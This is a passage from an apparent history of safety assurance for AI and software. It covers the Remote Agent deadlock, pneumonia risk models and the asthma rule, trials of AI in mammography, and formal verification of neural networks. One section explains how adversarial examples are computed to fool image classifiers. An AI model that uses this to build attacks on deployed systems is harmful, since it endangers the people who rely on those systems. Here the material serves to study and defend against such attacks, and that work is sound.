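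Bernard and colleagues argued that Remote Agent was no riskier in kind than the conventional software that already protected spacecraft from faults, and that testing could justify confidence in both. The team found and fixed 100 to 200 bugs in 18 months of testing on simulators. As a last defence, a single command from the ground or from the spacecraft's own fault protection could shut Remote Agent down.

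Remote Agent took control on the morning of Monday, 17 May 1999. About 20 hours later, according to SpaceDaily's *Bug In Deep Space Infects HAL* (1999), it failed to turn off the ion engine as planned. The executive had stopped issuing commands, although the rest of the spacecraft was healthy. By then Remote Agent had achieved 70% of its objectives. The team found the cause that afternoon and completed the other 30% in a six-hour run on Friday. They had also written a correction, but mission managers decided not to send it because it had undergone little testing and the fault was very unlikely to recur. JPL's *Remote Agent Experiment Meets All Objectives* (1999) called the experiment a success, which it was by the objectives NASA had set.

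### The same mistake twice

The executive had stopped because of a deadlock, in which two processes each wait for the other and neither can continue. Havelund, Lowry and colleagues, in *Formal Analysis of the Remote Agent Before and After Flight*, explain how it happened:

1. Process A checks whether a new message has arrived from process B, and finds none.
2. Before A does anything else, a message from B arrives.
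3. A, acting on its earlier check, goes to sleep until the next message.
4. B waits for a reply before it sends another message, so both wait for ever.

The usual remedy is to make the check and the decision to sleep a single step that nothing can interrupt.

In 1997 the same group of researchers had found this mistake in another part of the executive. They used SPIN, a model checker, a program that explores every possible sequence of events in a simplified model of a system and reports any that violates a stated property. One property was that a task must release everything it has reserved before it ends. Each run took at most 20 seconds, but the researchers had spent about 12 person-weeks turning part of the code into a model. They found five errors, four of them caused by unlucky timing. The developers corrected the code the group had examined, but they later wrote the code that failed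 in flight, and nobody checked it in the same way.

More than 300 hours of testing on JPL's most realistic test equipment had missed the flight error. This is not surprising, because two processes of only ten steps each can interleave in 184,756 ways, and a tester has little control over which one occurs. Under the formula for failure-free testing, 300 hours without a failure also cannot rule out, at the 95% level, a rate of one failure in every 100 hours. At that rate, a 20-hour flight has an 18% chance of failing. Even this estimate assumes that events had the same timing in flight as on the ground, and they did not.

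After the failure, Havelund and colleagues spent a weekend trying to find the error, knowing only that it involved communication between the planner and the executive. One team picked out about 700 suspicious lines of code, and a second team modelled them and found the deadlock with a model checker. Members of both teams recognised the pattern from 1997, so the exercise was not a completely fair test of the method. It does show that model checking could have found the error before launch if someone had applied it to that code.

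Any program with several processes can deadlock, so the deadlock is not evidence for or against AI planning. The model checking covered a few stated properties of one part of the executive, in a model whose accuracy the researchers had judged informally. It did not show that Remote Agent would make good plans, and SPIN would not have detected an error in Livingstone's description of a valve. Within those limits, formal analysis provided what 300 hours of testing could not, and spacecraft engineers continued to use it. *Mars Code* (2014), an article on software for later missions, describes model checking as a way to look for deadlocks and similar timing errors in the most intricate parts of a program.

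## Learned models in medicine, 1995 to 2026

Remote Agent reasoned from engineers' descriptions of a spacecraft. In the same years, medical researchers were training models on hospital records. Researchers usually judge such a model by setting some of the records aside before training and testing how well it predicts the outcomes in them. A good score shows that the model can predict what happened to past patients, but not that future patients will do better if doctors use it.

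### Predicting deaths from pneumonia

In the 1990s a group based mainly in Pittsburgh wanted to help doctors decide which pneumonia patients could safely stay at home, where treatment is cheaper and more comfortable. For *An evaluation of machine-learning methods for predicting pneumonia mortality* (1997), Cooper, Aliferis and colleagues used the records of 14,199 adults, about 11% of whom had died, from 78 American hospitals. They built eight models from 9,847 cases and tested them on the other 4,352. The models could use 46 facts about each patient, such as age, breathing rate and blood test results.

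Accuracy alone would have been a poor measure, because a program that predicts survival for every patient is right 89% of the time but useless. Ambrosino, Buchanan and colleagues (1995), in *The use of misclassification costs to learn rule based decision support models*, pointed out that the most accurate model may not meet a clinic's requirements. Sending home a patient who needs hospital care is a much worse mistake than admitting one who does not.

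Cooper and his co-authors had each of eight models pick out the patients most likely to survive, then counted how many of them had died. For seven of the eight models, at most two of the roughly 435 patients in the tenth ranked safest had died. The neural network was among the best, but all eight error rates were within one percentage point of each other. None differed significantly from that of logistic regression, a standard statistical method that adds up weighted risk factors.

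Rich Caruana, who had worked on the 1997 study, and his colleagues describe a clearer lead for neural networks in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou et al., 2015). They measure accuracy by the AUC, the chance that a model assigns a higher risk to a random patient who died than to a random patient who survived, so guessing gives 0.5. On another set of pneumonia patients, the networks reached 0.86 and logistic regression 0.77. On the 14,199 patients, the networks were ahead by only about 0.02.

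### The asthma rule

The project decided not to use the networks on patients because a different program, which learned if-then rules from the records, had produced a rule linking asthma to a lower risk of death in pneumonia patients. Doctors know that asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous.

As the records showed, asthmatics with pneumonia did die at a lower rate than other pneumonia patients, because hospitals usually admitted them straight to intensive care and the treatment worked well. Caruana (2017) notes in *Transparent ML* that asthmatics also tend to seek help sooner.

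Suppose that 5% of asthmatics with pneumonia die if treated in intensive care, and 20% would die if sent home. A model that gives them a 5% risk is accurate on the test data, because the test patients also had intensive care. If a hospital sent 1,000 asthmatics home because of that prediction, 200 would die instead of 50. More test data from the same hospitals would not reveal the problem, and a model that gave the true risk at home would score worse.

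Cooper and his co-authors recognised that, because all their data came from hospital patients, they had to assume that anyone with a very low risk of dying in hospital would also have a very low risk at home. Asthmatics violate this assumption. Assigning patients at random to hospital or home would have produced the right data, but it would have been unethical. The researchers suggested giving a randomly chosen group of doctors access to the program and comparing their patients' outcomes with those of other doctors' patients. They wrote that high accuracy was probably a "necessary, but insufficient, condition" for improving care.

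The networks had almost certainly learned the asthma pattern as well. The group could have corrected this, for example by retraining them without asthmatics. But it had found the problem only by reading the rules, and nobody could search a network's roughly 600 weights for similar patterns. If pregnant women had also received especially intensive care, a network might recommend sending them home. The group preferred logistic regression, which had learned the same asthma pattern but let people correct it by changing one weight.

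The 1997 paper lists asthma as a variable but does not mention the rule, so the story depends on what Caruana and his co-authors wrote in 2015. The rules were also harder to read than the story suggests. The rule sets in the 1997 study contained between 90 and 427 rules, so a less surprising mistake might have gone unnoticed.

### A model that doctors can edit

For the 2015 paper, Caruana and his co-authors returned to the 14,199 patients with an additive model. It calculates a score for each patient:

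score = baseline + f₁(age) + f₂(asthma) + f₃(temperature) + …

Each f is a curve that the computer learns from the data and that people can view as a graph. The model also has a few terms for pairs of features, such as age and cancer. The predicted risk of death is 1/(1 + e^(−score)).

The baseline score is about −2.2, which corresponds to a risk of 10%. An age of 86 adds 0.35 and a fever above 41.5 °C adds about 1. If nothing else changes the score, it comes to −0.85, a risk of about 30%. A doctor can see how much each fact contributed.

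The model had 56 terms and an AUC of 0.857, compared with 0.843 for logistic regression. Its asthma graph showed the old pattern of lower predicted risk for asthmatics. An expert can delete that graph or redraw it so that asthma raises the risk. Because each graph averages zero over the training patients, deleting one does not change the average prediction.

Two other graphs showed that a history of chest pain and chronic lung disease also lowered the predicted risk, and Caruana and his co-authors suspected the same cause. In the talk *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, Caruana said that the networks of the 1990s had probably learned the chest pain pattern too. Nobody had noticed because the rule-learning program had not produced a rule about it. If so, the group's concern about undetected problems was justified.

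Someone still has to recognise the mistakes in a readable model. Any doctor would question the asthma graph, but the jump in risk at age 86 in another graph is harder to judge. It might be an artefact, or doctors may treat people over 85 differently. The records do not show how asthmatics would have fared at home, so an expert who redraws the asthma graph has to judge what the new value should be. Even then, the model may still retain part of the old pattern through related features such as wheezing.

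Whether the asthma graph is wrong depends on how the model is used. Caruana (2022), in *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, points out that the original model suits a health insurer, which wants to know how patients fare under the care they get. A doctor deciding whether to provide that care needs the repaired model.

None of this work tested whether patients benefited. The 2015 model was assessed on old records, and *Predicting dire outcomes of patients with community acquired pneumonia* (Cooper, 2005) also relied on a retrospective evaluation.

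### Computer prompts on mammograms

Hospitals did adopt such software for breast screening. On 26 June 1998 the US Food and Drug Administration approved ImageChecker, which marks suspicious areas on mammograms, X-ray images of the breast, for a radiologist to examine. This is called computer-aided detection, or CAD. Programs of that generation typically measured features engineers chose, such as a spot's brightness and shape, and used a trained classifier to decide which spots to mark.

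According to Oncology NEWS International's *FDA Approves ImageChecker Computer System*, studies had found that ImageChecker raised radiologists' detection rate from about 80 cancers in 100 to almost 88. In 2002 Medicare, the public insurance scheme for older Americans, increased its payments for computer-aided detection (CAD). By 2008 radiologists used CAD for 74% of screening mammograms in the Medicare population.

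Researchers then examined how ImageChecker performed in practice, using records of 429,345 mammograms from 222,135 women at 43 facilities in three states between 1998 and 2002. Seven of the facilities introduced ImageChecker during this time. For every 1,000 mammograms, radiologists at those seven called back 31 more women than before and ordered about 20% more biopsies, or roughly three more, but found almost exactly the same number of cancers.

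*Diagnostic Accuracy of Digital Screening Mammography With and Without Computer-Aided Detection* (Lehman, Wellman and colleagues, 2015) covers 625,625 digital mammograms from 2003 to 2009, by which time radiologists had more experience with CAD. The table compares the two studies. Sensitivity is the share of cancers that screening detects, and specificity is the share of women without cancer who get a negative result.

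| Measure | Seven facilities, before CAD | Seven facilities, with CAD | Lehman and colleagues, without CAD | Lehman and colleagues, with CAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 80.4% | 84.0% | 87.3% | 85.3% |
| Specificity | 90.2% | 87.2% | 91.4% | 91.6% |
| Cancers found per 1,000 mammograms | 4.15 | 4.20 | 4.1 | 4.1 |

The fall in specificity at the seven facilities could not be due to chance, but the rise in sensitivity easily could, since only 156 of the women screened with CAD there had cancer. In the larger study, CAD made no clear difference to either measure, even after Lehman and her co-authors excluded each radiologist's first year of using it.

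The radiology news site AuntMinnie's 2008 article *Study finds that CAD improves mammography's sensitivity* reported that Gromet's group had found higher sensitivity with computer-aided detection (CAD) and only slightly more recalls. The article contrasted this with the less favourable result that Joshua Fenton's team had published in 2007. By 2015 Fenton was calling for Medicare to stop paying for CAD, according to The Hospitalist's *Rescind Medicare coverage of CAD*.

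### Why the early studies promised more

Many early laboratory studies used selected mammograms with a far higher proportion of cancers than in ordinary screening. Suppose a program marks 90% of cancers and makes two false marks on every mammogram. In a test set of 200 mammograms, half of them with cancer, it makes 90 correct marks and 400 false ones, so nearly one mark in five is correct. Among 1,000 women at a screening clinic, perhaps five have cancer, so the program makes four or five correct marks and 2,000 false ones, and only about one mark in 450 is correct.

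The program performs equally well in both settings, but the radiologist's task is completely different. Lehman and her co-authors calculated that even if CAD raised sensitivity by 20%, the most optimistic estimate, it would reveal about one extra cancer per 1,000 women. To catch that cancer, the radiologist would have to act on the one correct mark while dismissing 2,000 to 4,000 false ones.

Prompts may also affect how radiologists read the rest of the image. Lehman's group cites a reader study in which radiologists were less likely to report certain visible lesions if CAD had not marked them. Among 107 radiologists who worked both with and without CAD, sensitivity was 83.3% with it and 89.6% without. Lehman's group urged caution about this result because it came from a subgroup.

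Another large reader study found that CAD had no effect on radiologists' decisions. So Rushby's folklore that people either rely on such aids completely or ignore them is too simple here too. But either behaviour would explain why a program that finds cancers in a laboratory might not help a clinic find more.

The same gap between laboratory and clinic has appeared with deep learning. *ESR Essentials*, a set of recommendations from the European Society of Breast Imaging, cites a review in which AI had an AUC of 0.87 in reader studies of ordinary mammograms, against 0.81 for radiologists. When researchers compared AI with the decisions radiologists had originally made on consecutive screening patients, the two performed about equally well.

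### A randomised trial in Sweden

The MASAI (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence) trial tested deep learning in routine breast screening in Sweden, where two radiologists normally read each mammogram and breast radiologists are in short supply. The trial used Transpara, a deep network that scores each mammogram from 1 to 10. One radiologist read the mammograms that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. Transpara also marked suspicious areas, as CAD does.

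A radiologist could overrule Transpara's marks, but its score determined whether a second radiologist would read the image, so its role was more than advisory.

*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, *The Lancet*, 2026) reports the final results of a trial of AI-supported screening. The trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported or standard reading, according to HealthDay's *AI-supported mammography screening noninferior to double reading for interval cancer rate* (2026). The main outcome was interval cancers, which are cancers that screening missed and doctors diagnose before the next round or within two years of the last one. These tend to be more aggressive than cancers found at screening.

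| Measure | Standard reading | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 5.0 | 6.4 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.76 | 1.55 |
| Sensitivity | 73.8% | 80.5% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The AI also reduced the radiologists' reading workload by 44%. epocrates' *AI-assisted mammography matches standard double reading in major screening* notes that the gain in sensitivity was consistent across age groups and breast densities. Sensitivity looks lower than in the American studies partly because the Swedish researchers counted missed cancers over two years instead of one.

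The trial met its goal of showing non-inferiority, meaning that interval cancers with AI did not exceed the standard rate by more than a margin fixed in advance. The press release *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers*, published by ecancer, went further and stated that AI "reduces" later diagnoses by 12%. With about 53,000 women in each group, the rates correspond to roughly 82 interval cancers with AI and 93 with standard screening, a difference that could easily be due to chance. By the usual approximation, the data are consistent with anything from about a third fewer interval cancers with AI to 18% more.

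The higher sensitivity is also hard to interpret. Sensitivity is the number of cancers found at screening divided by that number plus the interval cancers, or 6.4/(6.4 + 1.55) = 80.5% with AI. Most of the increase comes from finding 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women, since interval cancers fell by only 0.21. Some of the extra cancers would probably have been found at a later screening, and some might never have caused harm. According to *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, an expert position paper, a real benefit is more likely because most of the extra cancers were small, invasive tumors that had not spread to the lymph nodes. The results do not yet show whether fewer women die.

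### What the trial adds

ImageChecker's approval studies could not show how women would fare in everyday screening, and the later studies of clinics compared groups that might have differed in other ways. MASAI randomly assigned women to AI-supported reading, so other differences between the groups should be small. The trial also tested the program together with the radiologists who used it, so any cancers they missed by trusting its marks too much would count against the AI group. Researchers followed the women for two years, which allowed them to count cancers that nobody had seen on the original images.

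The trial also included a planned safety analysis of its first 80,033 women. *Augmentation or erosion*, a 2026 review, reports that this analysis found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.1 without. The difference was not quite statistically significant, but it gave reassurance that AI was not reducing detection.

MASAI measured what happened to patients, whereas MYCIN's evaluation had compared the program's prescriptions with those of doctors on ten old cases. Earlier randomised trials had already tested computer prompts. *Single reading with computer-aided detection for screening mammography* (2008) randomly assigned 31,057 women, but it compared one radiologist using CAD with two radiologists. American clinics mostly needed to know whether CAD improved the work of a single radiologist.

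A trial can still miss a problem like the asthma rule. If a program helps most patients but harms a small group, the average outcome may improve, and the group may be too small for the harm to show. Researchers have to decide which groups to examine, much as engineers have to think of a hazard before they can guard against it.

### Other clinics and later versions

When MASAI published its final results, no other randomised trial of AI-supported mammography screening had reported any, according to AuntMinnie's *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, reduces workload*. The trial took place within one country's screening programme. A clinic where only one radiologist reads each mammogram cannot reduce its workload by removing a second reading, and its patients and X-ray machines may differ from those in the trial.

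*Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* reports a study of Google's mammography AI in Britain's National Health Service. On 115,973 past mammograms, the system had a sensitivity of 54.1%, against 43.7% for the first radiologist, with slightly lower specificity. The follow-up lasted 39 months, so these figures include many cancers that appeared long after the screening. When the researchers ran the system live at 12 sites, without letting it influence care, the new data differed enough from the old that they had to reset the threshold for calling a mammogram suspicious. A hospital that used the old threshold would have had a different balance of missed cancers and false alarms from the published results.

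A program's effect also depends on how radiologists use it. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes a Swedish study, ScreenTrustCAD, in which two radiologists read each mammogram without seeing the AI's results. If the AI's score was high enough, the case went to a group discussion even when neither radiologist had selected it. This keeps the AI's prompts from influencing the radiologists' own judgement, but it saves them less work than MASAI's method.

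The software also changes. MASAI used version 1.7 of Transpara. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* compares versions 1.7 and 2.1 of apparently the same program on Norwegian mammograms. The newer version gave the top score to 93.5% of the cancers that radiologists had found at screening, up from 87.1% with the older one. Under MASAI's rules, more of these cancers would therefore get a second reader. The newer version did no better on interval cancers, giving the top score to 44.5% of them, compared with 45.0% for the older version.

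These figures suggest that version 2.1 is at least as good, but they again come from old mammograms. They can't show how radiologists would respond to its scores and marks, or how many more images would need a second reader. Nobody can repeat a trial of 100,000 women for every release, so even with rules for updating approved devices, a hospital that relies on MASAI to justify using a later version needs other evidence that the trial's result still applies.

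## Deep networks and attempts to prove them safe, 2012 to 2026

Transpara, the program in the Swedish screening trial, uses a kind of image recognition that became practical after 2012. Researchers could test it by counting the cancers detected while a radiologist read every mammogram. A car maker that wants to use a deep network for automatic emergency braking has a harder task. Rueß and Burton (2022) point out in *Safe AI* that such a brake must react faster than a driver can, so nobody can step in to correct it, and that braking at the wrong moment can itself cause severe harm. The car maker therefore needs strong evidence of safety before it sells the first car.

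### No definition of a pedestrian

Engineers can easily write a requirement for the whole car, such as "stop before hitting a pedestrian whenever the brakes allow it". But to verify the network that interprets the camera image, they need a requirement that states which combinations of pixel values show a pedestrian. Even a small colour image of 224 by 224 pixels contains 150,528 values, each giving the brightness of red, green or blue at one point. Nobody can write such a requirement, although almost anyone can recognise a pedestrian at a glance. A raincoat, a wheelchair or a low sun changes thousands of the values, but the image still shows a pedestrian.

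Developers collect pictures, have people label them and train a network on them, so the labelled pictures take the place of the written requirement. Zhao, Banks and colleagues (2020), in *A Safety Framework for Critical Systems Utilising Deep Neural Networks*, call such a data set at best an "incomplete description of the problem". It might give the right answer for a million pictures, but it leaves the answer for all others unspecified. Some pictures do not even have one right answer, because people label them differently. They may disagree, for example, about whether a reflection in a shop window counts as a pedestrian.

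Expert systems often lacked a specification too, but their developers could usually write part of one. One example is Rushby's rule that an aircraft is hostile if its fire-control radar is locked on you. The rule covers only some aircraft, but a program can check it. It is hard to think of even one useful rule like this about pixels.

Rueß and Burton use the term "semantic gap" for the difference between what people intend a system to do and what they have specified. Neural networks cause only part of this gap. Much of it comes from the road, where unforeseen situations arise and conditions change after the car has been designed. A conventional program would face the same difficulties. Certification, however, assumes that developers have a correct and complete specification before the system goes into operation.

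Without a specification, developers mostly judge a network by its accuracy on pictures set aside for testing. A result published in 2013 showed that they may learn little from a high score.

### Changes too small to see

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, made a network misclassify pictures it had classified correctly by changing them so slightly that people could hardly see the difference. They calculated which small change would increase the network's error the most. A second network, trained on different examples, could also misclassify the same altered pictures, so the weakness was not limited to one training run. Researchers call such inputs adversarial examples.

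Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, argued that the main cause is that networks behave too much like weighted sums. Suppose that a network's score for "pedestrian" really were a weighted sum of the 150,528 numbers, each between 0 and 1, and that every weight were either 0.01 or −0.01. An attacker changes each number by 1/255, the smallest step that an ordinary image file can record, and always in the direction that lowers the score. The score falls by

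150,528 × 0.01 × 1/255 = 5.9.

If the attacker chose the directions at random, most of the changes would cancel out, and the score would typically move by only about 0.015. The calculated change is nearly 400 times as effective as random noise of the same size. A tester who tries thousands of ordinary or noisy photographs may therefore miss the problem.

A car will rarely encounter an adversarial example of this kind unless an attacker calculates the worst possible change to a picture, because rain and dirt are unlikely to produce that change by chance. The discovery matters for safety mainly because it shows that a network can classify one picture correctly and still misclassify another that looks identical. Rushby had raised the same concern about rule-based systems in 1988.

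One remedy is adversarial training, in which developers generate adversarial examples and train the network to classify them correctly. Goodfellow and his co-authors used it to reduce a network's errors on handwritten digits. Researchers have since published many new attacks and defences, but the weakness remains, as the title of *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) indicates. Convolutional networks are the usual kind for images. A network that withstands every known attack may still fail against a new one. Some researchers therefore train networks so that it is easier to prove that no small change to an input can alter the answer.

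*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, by Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), gives figures for some of the best networks of this type. CIFAR-10 is a standard collection of tiny pictures in ten classes, such as cats and trucks, and TinyImageNet is a harder one with 200 classes.

| Pictures | Largest change allowed to each number | Correct on unaltered pictures | Correct, with proof that no allowed change alters the answer |
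|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 2/255 | 83.5% | 66.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 57.2% | 35.5% |
| TinyImageNet | 1/255 | 41.2% | 27.8% |

Networks trained only for accuracy classify well over 95% of CIFAR-10 pictures correctly. A car maker that chose the network in the first row would accept many more ordinary mistakes to get a guarantee against changes that hardly anyone can see, and the guarantee would cover only two pictures in three. For 6.6% of the pictures, the verification program reached no result within 1,000 seconds. For about 11%, the network's original answer was correct, but an allowed change alters it.

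### A proof about two units

No program can try every possible input, so a proof has to deal with whole ranges of inputs at once. Most of the methods apply to networks built from rectified linear units, or ReLUs. A ReLU outputs its input if that is positive and 0 otherwise. Here is a network with two of them:

y = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 1).

Suppose that x can be anything from −1 to 2, and that engineers want to prove that y is never below 0.

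The quickest method is to calculate an interval for each part. ReLU(x) lies between 0 and 2. Since x − 1 lies between −2 and 1, ReLU(x − 1) lies between 0 and 1. The lowest possible y is therefore 0 − 1 = −1, and the highest is 2 − 0 = 2. Both bounds are valid, but they do not prove that y is at least 0. To reach −1, x would have to be 2 in one unit and 0 or less in the other. The interval method includes this impossible case because it does not account for both units receiving the same x.

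Splitting the problem into cases solves it:

- If x is below 0, both units output 0, so y = 0.
- If x is between 0 and 1, only the first unit is on, so y = x, which lies between 0 and 1.
- If x is above 1, both units are on, so y = x − (x − 1) = 1.

So y is never below 0. Like Rushby's proof about grocery bags, this one covers every permitted input.

The difficulty is that the number of cases can double with each added unit. Each unit can be on or off, so two units have up to four combinations (in this example, having only the second unit on is impossible), and three have up to eight. With 300 units there could be 2³⁰⁰ cases, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) proved in *Reluplex* that the problem is NP-complete. It therefore belongs to a large family of problems for which nobody knows a method that is always fast, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists.

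In practice a program can often avoid most of the cases by using better bounds. For x between −1 and 2, ReLU(x) is never below x/3, and ReLU(x − 1) is never above (x + 1)/3. Therefore

y ≥ x/3 − (x + 1)/3 = −1/3.

This is much closer to 0 than the interval method's −1, because x appears in both bounds and cancels out. Splitting only the second unit into cases now completes the proof. If x is at most 1, the second unit outputs 0, so y equals ReLU(x), which cannot be negative. If x is above 1, both units are on, so y = 1. The leading tools work similarly, calculating bounds and splitting a unit into cases only where the bounds are too loose.

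### Networks to replace a table

Katz and his co-authors tested their program, also called Reluplex, on an early prototype of ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. ACAS Xu uses sensor data about a nearby aircraft, the "intruder", to decide whether its own aircraft should turn. Its developers had calculated the best advice for each situation in advance and stored it in a table. Its size, more than 2 gigabytes, was a concern because certified aircraft computers have little memory. A set of 45 neural networks that imitated the table needed less than 3 megabytes.

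Each network has 300 ReLUs in six layers. Its five inputs are the distance and direction to the intruder, the intruder's heading, and the speeds of the two aircraft. It scores five possible pieces of advice: "clear of conflict", a weak turn left or right, and a strong turn left or right. ACAS Xu gives the advice with the lowest score. It uses a separate network for each combination of the previous advice and the time left until the aircraft reach the same height.

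Earlier certification work on this family of systems included 1.5 million simulated encounters. Katz and colleagues considered this insufficient for neural networks, which also produce outputs for all the situations between the simulated ones.

Reluplex searches for an input that breaks a stated property. It builds on the simplex algorithm, a standard method for solving sets of linear inequalities, and at first lets some units have outputs that do not match their inputs. It then corrects these mismatches one at a time, and splits a unit into its on and off cases only after correcting it five times. If every case ends in a contradiction, no input breaks the property, so the property is proved. Splitting about a tenth of the units was often enough to settle all the others. Reluplex answered each of eight simple questions about these networks within 93 seconds, while the best of five general-purpose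 solvers answered only three within a four-hour limit.

The researchers then checked ten properties. Property 3, for example, requires that a network never output "clear of conflict" when an intruder is 1,500 to 1,800 feet away, almost straight ahead and approaching at high speed. The times in the table are totals for the checks that Reluplex completed.

| Property | Networks checked | Result | Time |
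|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Distant, slow intruder: the score for "clear of conflict" stays below a limit | 45 | Proved for 41, no answer for 4 | 110 hours |
| 2. Same situation: "clear of conflict" never has the worst score | 36 | Proved for 1, counterexamples for 35 | 23 hours |
| 3. Intruder ahead and approaching: never "clear of conflict" | 42 | Proved for all | 8 hours |
| 4. Slower intruder ahead, moving away: never "clear of conflict" | 42 | Proved for all | 3.5 hours |
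| 5, 6, 9 and 10. Correct advice in four particular situations | 1 each | Proved | 5 to 50 hours each |
| 7. Large difference in height: never a strong turn | 1 | No answer | – |
| 8. Large difference in height, previous advice "weak left": only "weak left" or "clear of conflict" | 1 | Counterexample | 11 hours |

Altogether, Reluplex produced 130 proofs and 36 counterexamples, and failed to answer five questions.

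The counterexample to property 8 revealed a mistake in the network, which disagreed with the table. Simulations had already shown this disagreement, and the researchers expected retraining to correct it. For property 2, they decided that the networks were acceptable and the property was too strict. The networks are strongly biased towards repeating their previous advice, so they may continue to recommend a turn when the intruder is far away. A verifier can find a conflict between a network and a requirement, but somebody still has to decide which is wrong, and a developer under time pressure may be tempted to decide that it is the requirement.

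Even with all ten properties proved, an aircraft that followed the advice might still collide with another. To rule that out, engineers would also need a model of how both aircraft move, which Katz and his co-authors left for later work. Reluplex also used ordinary computer arithmetic, which rounds numbers. The researchers monitored the rounding errors and kept them small, but acknowledged that they could not guarantee every proof was sound.

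### Feet and degrees, but not pixels

Engineers could write these properties because each input to ACAS Xu is a physical quantity, so "straight ahead" can be expressed as a range of angles and "close" as a range of distances. They could also compare the networks with the original table, which gave the intended advice. But for a network that processes camera images, no range of pixel values means "a pedestrian straight ahead", and the intended answers are known only for the pictures that people have collected and labelled.

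The difference is in the kind of input, and some industrial networks have inputs as meaningful as those of ACAS Xu. Collins Aerospace, an aircraft equipment supplier, contributed three networks to the verification competition. They use sensor readings to estimate how much longer an aircraft part will last. Its engineers could require, for instance, that the estimate stay within a stated range as long as certain readings stay within theirs. Seven tools solved all 62 Collins problems.

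For images, researchers mostly check local robustness instead. A network is locally robust at a picture if it gives the same answer for every picture whose pixel values each differ from the original's by no more than a chosen amount, δ. Someone still has to label the original picture, but the check doesn't require a general definition of a pedestrian. The same definition of robustness works for other inputs. At one of the five points where Katz and colleagues tested an ACAS Xu network, Reluplex found an input within δ = 0.05 that changed the network's advice, and proved that there was none within δ = 0.025.

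### What the tools could do by 2026

The verification competition has taken place every year since 2020. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, by Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), reports that eight teams entered that year. In 2026 the organisers tested 13 tools on rented computers of equal cost. Every problem consists of a network, a property and a time limit. Tools earn 10 points for a correct proof or counterexample and lose 150 for a wrong answer.

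The ACAS Xu networks are now an easy test. Three tools solved all 186 problems about them within the limit of 116 seconds per problem, producing 139 proofs and 47 counterexamples. Reluplex had averaged 2.7 hours for each of its 41 proofs of property 1. Some of the improvement comes from running the calculations on graphics processors, and some from better bounds.

The winner, a tool called α,β-CROWN, answered 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main part of the competition, or 94%. This does not mean that it could verify 94% of the networks in use. The largest network has 138 million weights, about 10,000 times as many as an ACAS Xu network, but only 18 of the problems concern it, and some of these allow only one pixel to change. The competition includes newer types of network mainly in reduced form. Its vision transformers, a design that has become common in image recognition, have two or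 three layers and about 70,000 weights, and recognise only about 60% of unaltered pictures. Its object detector works on images of 52 by 52 pixels. α,β-CROWN answered 38 of 60 deliberately difficult problems about networks trained for robustness, including those in the table above.

The verification tools also make mistakes. Eight of the 13 gave at least one answer that was wrong or lacked a valid counterexample. The winner had one such answer, and a tool called Agate had 955, largely because of a late bug in the code that wrote its counterexamples. Anyone can expose a false counterexample by running the network on it. False proofs are more dangerous because they look like true ones. The competition therefore includes problems with known answers and others with hidden counterexamples that are hard to find.

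Rounding also remains a problem, because many verification methods assume exact arithmetic while the computer running the network rounds its results. An input very close to the boundary between two answers may therefore fall on different sides of it on different machines.

Ladner and colleagues say that, as a long-term goal, tools should write out their proofs so that another program can check them. This is the same idea as Elektra's safety bag, since a proof is usually easier to check than to find. Vibecheck, the tool in second place, gives a further reason for such checks, because two researchers created it in two months by having an AI model, Claude, write the code. The judges recorded no wrong answers from it, but an engineer using its proofs in a safety case would have to justify trusting the program.

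### Is local robustness evidence of safety?

Katz and colleagues regard robustness against adversarial inputs as a safety consideration. Zhao and colleagues accept proofs of local robustness as evidence for modest claims about a network, but think these proofs alone cannot show that a whole system is safe.

This caution is justified because a network's answers can be consistent, as robustness requires, and still be wrong. A network that answered "no pedestrian" to every picture would be perfectly robust. Researchers can deal with this by counting only pictures the network classifies correctly, as in the table of CIFAR-10 results, but the proofs then apply only to those pictures and slightly altered versions of them.

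These surroundings are very small. Suppose a picture shows a black coat against a white wall, and the camera moves so that everything shifts sideways by one pixel. Along the edge of the coat, some pixel values change from 0 to 1, which is 255 times the change that a proof with δ = 1/255 allows. A person would see the same scene, but the proof no longer applies. Some problems in the competition deal with camera movement, but the examples given are a shift of a hundredth of a millimetre and a rotation of 0.00025 degrees. A car's camera moves much further than that between frames.

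Robustness proofs still have some value. They let a tester extend a correct result on one input to similar inputs. They are also directly relevant where someone may tamper with the input. When a proof fails, the counterexample gives developers a specific weakness to investigate.

A more ambitious approach is to describe images by physical quantities. In one group of competition problems, one network generates the view from a car, given the distance to the vehicle ahead and four other numbers that vary the surroundings. A second network estimates the distance from that image. The verifier treats the two as one large network and checks that the estimate stays close to the given distance. The requirement is in metres, much like those for ACAS Xu. Of 21 such problems, the best tools proved eight and found counterexamples to twelve. The proofs cover only scenes that the first network can generate,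 so someone has to validate its images against real roads. Littlewood and Strigini had the same doubt about simulated environments.

A safety case also needs an estimate of how often the network will fail in use. Zhao and his co-authors define this as the total probability of the inputs it gets wrong. A proof about one picture and others nearly identical to it hardly changes the estimate, because a camera will almost never record any of them. They therefore suggest using robustness proofs, together with evidence about the training data and the development process, to support a limited prior belief, such as 90% confidence that the network fails no more than once in 10,000 uses. Successful operation then increases this confidence.

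The assessor does not have to say how bad the network might be in the remaining 10% of cases, because the calculation assumes the least favourable possibility that fits the stated belief. This is roughly a network just good enough to have passed the trial by luck, but bad enough to fail soon afterwards.

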